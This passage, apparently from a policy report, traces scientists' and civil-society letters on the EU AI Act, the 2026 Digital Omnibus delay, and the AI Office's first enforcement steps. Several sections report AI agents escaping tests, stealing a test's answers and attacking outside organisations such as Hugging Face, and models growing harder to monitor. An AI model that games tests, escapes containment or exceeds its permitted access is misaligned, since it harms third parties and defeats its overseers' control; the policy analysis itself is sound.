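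Von der Leyen does not appear to have withdrawn the forecast, and later events have supported it more than the signatories expected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test through a previously unknown software flaw to steal the test's answers. People can still dispute whether that is human reasoning, but the forecast is now harder to dismiss as marketing.

The request about evidence is sound whether or not the three executives turn out to be right, because a Commission president should not rely on people whose companies profit from high expectations. Shrishak and Birhane see this reliance as part of a wider habit of adopting American executives' views in EU policy.

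### Letters about enforcement and money, 2026

In July 2026, as the Commission was about to gain its full powers over general-purpose models, researchers asked it to use them. Bengio, Russell and several MEPs signed a letter to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* apparently describes the same letter, reporting that dozens of AI experts supported it and that it urged officials to act as soon as concerns arose.

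The AI Office preferred to start by talking to companies. Before the letter, it had said that technical talks had been its main tool and would, "if anything, intensify" after August (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*). Virkkunen promised in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The summer's hacking incidents would probably have led to those questions even without the letter.

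Some scientists wanted less regulation. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) was published on 15 October as a joint appeal from 27 scientists and 27 entrepreneurs, although its text gives the number of signatories as 59. It went to the EU's 27 national leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. The signatories called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" and wanted further "binding simplification" of digital law, as well as a dedicated share of the EU's 2028–2034 budget for AI. Governments are still negotiating that budget and have not yet decided.

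### The demands beside the results

| Appeal | Demand | What the EU did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues, April 2023 | Duties from the development stage | Duties for every model maker, but full risk assessment only for the most powerful models | Partly met |
| | A very broad definition | Covers models with "significant generality", so not a tool that only predicts health risks | Partly met |
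| | No escape through a disclaimer | No such exemption for model makers | Met |
| | Broad evaluation, with outside consultation | Evaluation for the top tier only; about 1,000 participants in the code | Partly met |
| LAION, April 2023 | Exemptions for open-source models | Exempt from two duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Partly met |
| | Rules in proportion to risk | Two tiers of duties | Met |
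| | Reconsider "general purpose AI" | Kept the term, with a new definition | Partly met |
| | Public supercomputers for research | Not in the Act; separate funding for AI computing centres | Partly met |
| LAION, September 2023 | Regulate applications, not models | Regulates both | Rejected |
| AI4People Institute, November 2023 | No self-regulation | Legal duties, with fines | Met |
| | Quick approval | Adopted before the June 2024 elections | Met |
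| Hinton and others, June 2025 | Compulsory assessment of risks to fundamental rights | Compulsory to consider, but not on the main list | Partly met |
| | No dilution of the code | Kept outside testing, cut publication | Partly met |
| Scientists' letter on "AI hype", November 2025 | Withdraw the forecast | No apparent withdrawal | Rejected |
| Bengio and others, July 2026 | Active use of enforcement powers | Questions to two companies by November | Partly met so far |

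The scientists did best when they asked for what many of the negotiators already wanted. For example, Parliament had decided on binding rules before the AI4People Institute wrote to the three governments. A letter like that will look successful whether or not it persuaded anyone. The two clear rejections came when scientists asked EU institutions to reverse a position they had taken in public.

### How could a letter change a law?

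A letter can protect a politician who takes a contested position. An MEP accused of threatening European industry can answer that leading researchers support the same rule. AI4People Institute seems to have hoped for this, since it copied its letter to Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Spanish prime minister and the commissioner Thierry Breton. But AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) acknowledged that Breton had criticised the three governments days earlier, so he hardly needed persuading. Better evidence of the letter's influence would be a negotiator quoting it in the talks, or later saying that it had changed a colleague's mind.

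Press attention is easier to demonstrate than influence on the rules. Kroet reported on the November 2023 letter for Euronews within three days. The Dutch group ALLAI, whose president signed the June 2025 letter, lists coverage of it by Euractiv and a Financial Times newsletter in *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks*. To show influence, someone would need to find a minister or official who changed position after having to respond to such coverage.

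The third way is to supply text, which researchers could trace by comparing a letter with successive drafts of the law. Most of these letters contained little that a negotiator could copy. The policy brief came closest to proposing an amendment when it objected to the disclaimer exemption. That exemption did disappear, but it was part of the Council's plan to extend the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, and it had little purpose once negotiators replaced that plan with separate duties for model makers.

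The organisers' accounts don't show whether the letters changed the EU's rules. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* sets out the brief's arguments and names the organisers, but claims no effect on the law. If Bouwen is right that EU institutions give access to lobbyists who supply useful information, a short letter from famous people should matter less than months of technical advice, but Bouwen did not test open letters. Interviews with the AI Act's negotiators, checked against their weekly drafts, would be much better evidence.

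### Prestige and expertise

Coverage of the June 2025 letter prominently featured Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics and Acemoglu's in economics, though neither prize shows that its winner knows how to write a code of practice. Critics can reasonably object that such letters rely on authority from one subject when addressing another. Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, adds that experts have interests of their own, and compares them to doctors, who know a great deal about medicine but are only one of the groups with a stake in health policy.

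LAION's supporters fit that description fairly well. They knew how open-source models work, but much of their letter was about competition and European sovereignty, and some of them would have benefited from the supercomputers they asked for. LeCun's employer was also lobbying on the Act.

Defenders of the letters reply that no single profession covers the whole subject. Computer scientists can say whether a small company can fix a model's bias, while lawyers are better placed to judge whether a voluntary code would bind anyone. On that view, the law professors who signed the November 2023 letter were writing about their own field. Acemoglu has spent much of his career studying how institutions shape economies, which is closer to regulation than most computer science is. An open letter also names its signatories and usually their employers, so readers can check for conflicts of interest more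 easily than they could with a private meeting.

Politicians still can't settle a question by counting the scientists on each side. AI4People claimed that most of the scientific community agreed with it about the three governments, but its letter had 18 signatories, too few to establish that. Two months earlier, LAION had found eminent scientists who wanted to leave models unregulated.

### From signing letters to sending alerts

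The AI Act gives some scientists a more direct route, through a panel of independent experts that can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous. The MEPs who negotiated the Act pointed out in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the Commission can use such an alert to place a model in the systemic-risk tier, even if its training fell below the computing threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that officials expected to rely on alerts during the year before they could issue fines.

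Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the policy brief in April 2023, now chairs the panel, according to Uuk. Its vice-chair is Nick Moës, who led The Future Society at the time of the Paris summit. Markus Anderljung, another signatory of the brief, became a vice-chair of the code of practice. Signing the brief may not have helped Ó hÉigeartaigh or Anderljung get these positions, since both already worked at AI research centres.

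The panel has more legal weight than any open letter, so companies also have more reason to try to influence it. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly, and asked it to check every candidate for conflicts of interest.

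## Did civil society stop the EU from delaying the AI Act?

Campaigners did not stop the delay that mattered most to rights groups. In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, after a year of letters opposing the delay. But the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the groups helped save a public register that the Commission had wanted to cut back.

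### The case for a pause

Most duties on high-risk AI, such as hiring and policing software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies expected to comply by following technical standards that CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have written by then. In July 2025 a journalist suggested to the Commission that the standards would not be ready until summer 2026. That would have left companies a few weeks to adapt products they had spent years designing.

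The trade association CCIA Europe wanted the AI Act's implementation temporarily suspended for this reason. Stieffatre reports in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* that the association argued a pause would provide "legal certainty" and give companies a fair chance to comply. A small firm that guessed what the standards would require might have to pay for the same work twice.

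Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, gave the idea of a delay more authority. His 2024 report on European competitiveness had already warned that data rules could hold back AI companies. Draghi (2025) pointed out in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. He wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not ask to pause the rules for general-purpose models, because he thought the codes of practice had made companies' responsibilities clearer.

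At the start of July 2025, more than 40 company heads went further and asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on both sets of duties, including the duties on general-purpose models due to begin a month later. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The published version has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, several trade associations and the jigsaw maker Ravensburger.

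The argument about standards was much weaker for general-purpose models. Their makers were waiting for the code of practice instead, and the Commission published it within days of the letter.

### Which governments agreed

Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act at a ministers' meeting on 6 June (Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*). The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, was the first EU leader to call for a pause, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. He feared that applying the Act as planned could "lead to Europe falling behind technologically" (Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*).

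By October, supporters of a pause included Denmark, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Denmark had taken over as chair of the Council. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, saw no point in rules that companies could not follow and said, "It's our fault if we're not ready".

Several governments were partly to blame, since they had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause could lead governments to put off those appointments, and their unreadiness would then become another reason for a pause.

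It is harder to tell how much American pressure contributed. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act, according to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025). The Commission denied any influence, and its chief spokeswoman said the simplification of EU rules "started before the mandate of the president of the US" (Arab News' *EU bows to pressure on loosening AI, privacy rules* (2025)). That is a fair description of the general programme, since Draghi's report predates Trump's return to office, but the campaign to pause the AI Act grew only in mid-2025. Fear of a trade war probably made a concession to Washington more attractive, though the Polish, Swedish and Danish governments had enough reasons of their own.

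### A refusal, and then a letter

On 4 July 2025 the Commission appeared to reject the companies' request. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock", and ruled out a grace period or a pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

Campaigners could not claim this as a victory, because their main letter went out five days later. Regnier's answer was also less firm than it sounded. Regnier said the Commission could not ignore the deadlines because Parliament and the Council had put them into law. But the Commission could still propose changing them, and Regnier mentioned in the same answer that a "simplification omnibus" would follow later in the year.

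EDRi, BEUC, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law drafted the letter of 9 July (ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025)). The full text, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), lists 43 organisations and nine individuals as signatories.

They thought the case for a delay lacked credible evidence, and warned that even "targeted changes" could grow. They cited the example of the Commission's first omnibus, which had considerably weakened laws on companies' environmental and social duties and led to an investigation by the European Ombudsman. They also asked the Commission to set up the Act's advisory forum, which was meant to give civil society a formal voice and did not yet exist.

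Their most pointed argument was that industry was "mainly responsible" for the delay in the standards, because companies had so much influence over the drafting. They found it regrettable that parts of industry were now using that delay as an excuse. This complaint is reasonable against large technology firms with staff on the drafting committees, but less fair to a small company that makes software for schools and has never attended a meeting.

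Some MEPs were open to a compromise. Michael McNamara of Ireland thought a delay was acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work" (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*).

### The November letter and the proposal

In September, 470 organisations accused the EU of deregulating in the name of simplification, in a letter that ranged from the environment to surveillance (Wahl, *Civil Society Calls for Halt to Deregulation Wave*, 2025). By 7 November the Commission had changed its tone. Regnier now said that it was hearing concerns from industry and member states, and that the omnibus "would be the appropriate framework" for some of them (Bloomberg Government, *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package*, 2025).

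Leaked drafts set off the largest of the protests over digital rules. On 13 November, 127 organisations, including trade unions, Transparency International EU and the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and called on the Commission to stop all attempts to reopen the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws. Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* contains their statement.

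The groups also objected to the Commission's plan to drop a registration requirement. Under the Act, a company whose product falls into a high-risk area can decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk and is exempt, but it must list the product on a public EU register. Without this requirement, the groups warned, companies could exempt themselves secretly and "neither the public nor authorities would know".

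The Commission went ahead with the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November. It proposed that the high-risk duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. On the same day it proposed a separate law to loosen data protection and privacy rules (Inside Privacy's *European Commission's Proposal to Revise the EU's AI Rules*). Parliament and the Council were still arguing over the second proposal in November 2026.

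### Through Parliament and Council

Parliament agreed its changes on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). By then, both Parliament and the Council had decided to keep the register. Sixty signatories, including independent public authorities as well as campaign groups, had asked for this in EDRi's *Reject the proposals to undermine transparency in the AI Act*.

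As the final talks approached, 40 groups asked all three institutions to reject the omnibus completely. In Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, they objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and held no adequate public consultation, although it had promised only technical changes. They welcomed the decision to keep the register, but every version under negotiation still weakened the powers of equality and human rights bodies. They also feared that Parliament's plan for AI inside products already covered by other safety laws would reduce patients' protection from faulty medical AI.

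Disagreement over those products also delayed the deal, which negotiators had hoped to finish in late April (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached agreement on 6 May, and the governments' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

By then, voting against the omnibus meant letting the high-risk duties start in August without finished standards, which few politicians wanted to defend. On 16 June the European Parliament adopted the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its socialist group, which has more than 130 members, had opposed any delay the previous November. With so few votes against, most of the group must have voted for the omnibus, abstained or stayed away. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

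### The Act before and after

The table uses the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on sale | Exempt if on sale before August 2026, unless significantly changed | The same, but with the later dates above |
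| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with matching requirements by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Register of systems whose makers call them low-risk | Required | Required, with less information |
| Equality and human rights bodies | Can demand the Act's documents directly | Must go through the supervising authority |
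| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Supervises systems built by the maker of the underlying model | Sole supervisor of most of these, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |
| Sexual images of real people without consent; child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
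| Duties on general-purpose models | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The only direct change for general-purpose models is procedural. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force through a formal act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### What the rights groups lost

The delay will last longer for some people than the dates suggest. If, in November 2027, a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, the high-risk duties that begin a month later will not apply to that software unless the company significantly changes its design. It can also go on selling identical copies. Under the old timetable, the company would have had to launch before August 2026 to get the same exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

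Software makers update their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption. But they now have 16 more months to release systems under the old rules, and a reason not to redesign them afterwards.

The change affecting equality and human rights bodies is less visible but may last longer. If one of these bodies suspects that a recruitment tool rejects disabled people, it must now ask the supervising authority for the documents the Act requires. The authority has to respond "without undue delay", and the body keeps any powers it has under other laws. But the body depends on that authority, which may be understaffed or busy with other work.

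The groups were also right to object to the process, because the Commission changed a law that had barely started to apply and did not carry out the impact assessment it normally expects of itself.

### What they kept and gained

The register is the campaigners' best evidence that they influenced the omnibus. The Commission wanted to remove the registration requirement, campaigners objected to that specific change, and both Parliament and the Council restored the requirement. Public authorities had also objected, so the credit is shared. The success was also partial. Journalists can still use the register to find out that a system exists, but companies no longer have to summarise why they consider it exempt or list the countries where they sell it.

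The other successes in preserving the Act were smaller. Companies keep some responsibility for teaching their staff about AI. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, though the Commission can limit its requirements for them where other laws give equal protection. A leaked draft would have given makers of existing generative AI systems an extra year to start marking AI-generated content, but they got four months instead.

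The new ban, which the Commission had not proposed, is a clear gain. It covers apps made to "undress" people in photographs, as well as general image generators if users can easily produce such pictures and the maker has not installed adequate safeguards. Cartoons remain legal, as do pictures of people who have given explicit consent. Children's groups had asked in 2025 for the code of practice to cover the same material, so they at least helped put it on the agenda.

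The AI Office also gained power. If one company makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, the office supervises the chatbot as well. A national authority still supervises a travel agency that builds its own chatbot on the same model. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, demand access and impose fines, including daily ones. It can act on complaints, and it must tell a national authority within four months whether it will take up a case. This should help in countries where the national authority is weak, provided the office has enough staff. The law promises it "adequate resources" without giving a figure.

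### Too little, too late or too much?

The company heads had asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for most high-risk uses, 12 months for products and no delay for general-purpose models. They had also wanted simpler rules, but most of the high-risk requirements did not change. The scientists and entrepreneurs who wrote to EU leaders in October 2026 were still asking for more.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, agrees that little has changed. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the real faults are in the Act's design and that the delay only gives companies "more time to remain uncertain". The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, she argues, so a rule that suits one field may be almost meaningless in another. She adds that too few organisations are qualified to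 certify products under several laws at once.

She makes a strong case about the standards. The Commission had linked the new dates to whether the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council dropped that link and fixed the dates. That gives everyone a timetable, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay in 2027. Her criticism of the computing threshold for general-purpose models is less persuasive. She objects that only a few leading developers can apply it with confidence, but those are the developers it is meant for.

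Raposo thinks complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers and would have liked a bolder reform, while rights groups wanted the original Act properly enforced. The groups described the omnibus as deregulation. That is accurate for the exemption of older systems and the weaker access to documents, but the law also adds a ban and gives a regulator more power. Their warning about "the biggest rollback" was mostly about the proposals on privacy, so the AI law alone isn't enough to judge whether they exaggerated.

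### Why the catastrophic-risk groups had less at stake

People who are denied a job or a benefit by an algorithm need the high-risk rules, which govern how employers and welfare offices use AI. People who fear that AI will help build a biological weapon or escape human control rely mainly on the duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus.

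The signatures fit this explanation. The Future Society signed the July 2025 letter, when company heads were asking for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models too. Neither it nor the Future of Life Institute is among the 127 signatories of the November letter. This is weak evidence of indifference, because much of that letter was about privacy, which is outside their usual work. But they had less reason to spend their small lobbying budgets on keeping the original date for the rules on hiring software.

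The omnibus even helped them slightly by strengthening the office that supervises the most powerful models. It kept August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining the makers of those models.

It is hard to say who protected that date. The groups that wrote in July 2025 had defended the whole Act, but the companies had asked for a delay so late that the EU could hardly have passed a law in the month left before the first duties began. By the autumn, most of the large developers had signed the code of practice, and Draghi, the best-known supporter of a pause, was content to leave those rules alone.

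Groups focused on catastrophic risk still had reason to worry about the omnibus, because it showed that the EU was willing to reopen the AI Act within two years of its entry into force. The companies that wanted a pause on the rules for general-purpose models can ask again.

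## Is the EU enforcing its rules on the most powerful models?

The EU has started enforcing its rules, but so far only by asking companies for information. Between August and early December 2026, the AI Office sent several formal requests to companies that make general-purpose models. It had not announced an evaluation of any model, an order to change one, or a fine. That could soon change for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer.

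### What the AI Office can do, and in what order

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, a year after those duties began to apply. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act sets out a rough order for using these powers, and officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before most steps.

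| Power | When the AI Office can use it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a provider is complying | Several requests since August |
| Evaluate the model | If the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Order the provider to comply or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, after an evaluation raises serious concern | None announced |
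| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary | Mentioned in public as a last resort |
| Fine the provider | For breaking the rules or obstructing the steps above | None announced |

To evaluate a model, the AI Office can demand access to it, including its source code, and bring in outside experts. Withdrawing a model that runs on a company's own servers would mean cutting off customers in the EU. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve much less, because people would already have downloaded copies.

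The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers, for example, even if it never evaluates the company's model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is:

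3% × €10 billion = €300 million

That is less than a third of the maximum under ControlAI's draft British ban. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the office "very cooperative" until then. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that companies whose models have systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

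The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The chairs who wrote the code of practice's safety chapter had asked for the whistleblower channel a year earlier. This channel could be valuable because a company's written answers contain only what its managers know and choose to disclose.

By then, officials could ask about specific incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

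The Commission's first public reaction was mild. On 31 July senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Six weeks later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

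In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that officials had found the documents the two companies provided voluntarily insufficient. The AI Office's power to demand more is a small but useful difference from Britain, where AISI has no such power.

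The Commission asked for further details in November. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question matters beyond the summer's hacking because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing may not notice any further escape.

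OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests for information, but the Commission has not said what the replies contain. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

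### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Commission could lose a case over the summer's incidents because both companies' models escaped during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

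Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, since it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though lawmakers probably did not have in mind a laboratory test that reached the internet by accident.

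If the models involved were already available to European customers, the companies would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before release. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

The companies can reasonably argue that testers have to try to bring out dangerous behaviour, and will do less of this if every failed test may lead to a fine. Both companies also disclosed what had happened, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. A large fine might lead the next company to disclose less. But the victims were outside organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, so freedom to experiment is a weaker defence than it would be for a failure that stayed inside the laboratory.

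If the Commission's reading fails, the EU will have much the same gap as Britain, where MPs found no controls on how companies use models internally.

### The November campaign for full enforcement

In November, while the legal question was still unsettled, three campaign groups wrote to the EU's national leaders: The Future Society, the French group CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the danger had changed sharply during the year because the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, could carry out serious cyberattacks.

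The campaigners wanted the Commission to follow its questions with what Uuk calls the "full escalation ladder", which would mean using the Act rather than changing it. They also claimed that people had already lost control of AI systems, which then attacked European computer systems. The Commission was still asking the companies where the EU had been affected, so this claim went beyond what officials had confirmed.

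Their second demand was for the EU to become able to check companies' claims for itself. That would take more specialists. In July the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code of practice's chairs had assumed that between five and 15 companies would have models with systemic risk:

36 ÷ 15 = 2.4 staff per company

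36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 staff per company

A developer could assign more people than that to answering a single request. The unit can hire outside evaluators, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but someone on staff still has to judge the results. AISI, by contrast, has plenty of practical experience but no legal powers.

The campaigners' third request, which went beyond the Act, was for EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers in the world's banks and markets. That earlier board makes recommendations and cannot fine anyone, so a similar one for AI could share warnings between governments but would not replace the AI Office.

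They also argued that enforcement would help European companies. This is plausible for a small firm that builds products on an American model it cannot test. Some European developers would disagree, and the scientists and entrepreneurs behind The54 had asked the same leaders for simpler rules a month earlier.

### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

Campaigners now have formal places in the system they want the Commission to use. The Advisory Forum, made up of companies, civil society and other outsiders, advises the Commission and the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents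 commercial ones.

The forum can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board asks for them, but it cannot start an investigation. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for technical standards. Those standards matter most for high-risk systems, so the forum may be more useful to groups worried about hiring software than to those worried about superintelligence. In November its members were considering whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

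The Scientific Panel, led by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, has more direct influence over frontier models through its qualified alerts. The panel can issue an alert when a model seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk tier, and it must give its reasons and describe the facts. The AI Office may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company when the panel needs it for its work.

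The companies had disclosed the summer's incidents, so the Commission could start asking about them without an alert. The power to issue alerts would be more valuable if outside researchers found a danger that a developer had missed or kept quiet about.

### Influence, or a way to absorb critics?

A sceptic could see the forum as an easy way for the Commission to keep its critics busy. Members spend time on procedure and working groups, share the forum with the companies they criticise, and produce advice that officials can ignore. A co-chair who depends on officials for information may also hesitate to criticise them in public. The Commission was slow to hear from these groups. The rights groups that opposed the omnibus had asked for the forum in July 2025. In April 2026 many of them were still complaining, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, about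 delay and secrecy in setting it up.

The main reason to take part is to get information. At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A group that knows what worries officials can offer them evidence before they decide what to do. Leaving also has disadvantages, as Reporters Without Borders found with the code of practice.

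Lázaro Cabrera's organisation signed the April complaint before she became co-chair, so it has not stayed silent. A better test of whether the forum's members will criticise the AI Office will come if the office closes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases without acting.

The panel's independence is a separate concern. Its members are supposed to act as independent experts, so Moës cannot represent The Future Society there. But the society is campaigning for the Commission to evaluate models, and Moës, its former director, helps lead a panel that can prompt an evaluation. A company facing an alert from the panel would surely point this out. The panel could best respond by publishing enough evidence for outsiders to judge the alert on its merits, though commercial secrets would limit what it could release.

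### Calls for an international agreement

European leaders are also asking for rules that would bind companies everywhere. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

President Macron followed on 9 November with a voluntary initiative. Supporters of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirm a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, useful and widely available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, promising mechanisms to shut systems down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the call lacked enforcement power. The Seoul summit drew a similar objection, though PauseAI later made good use of the promises companies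 gave there.

The American midterm elections gave Brussels some hope of a stronger agreement. The Financial Times, cited by Uuk, reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact because it expected a weakened President Trump to find one harder to resist. Von der Leyen saw a chance to work with the new Congress but thought it would take time. EU ministers also called for a pact on 1 December, after a new warning from Anthropic, according to *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, BriefTea's short summary of a Politico story.

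Unlike Sobel's British bill, none of these initiatives would ban superintelligence. Some people in Brussels are sympathetic to the idea of a ban, and PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes MEPs who take the danger seriously. But this is a campaign group's account of its own lobbying, and acknowledging a risk commits an MEP to even less than signing ControlAI's statement commits a British politician.

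The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models but lets them do it themselves. The 21 leaders' September call for compulsory testing worldwide would therefore go further than EU law if they meant independent testing.
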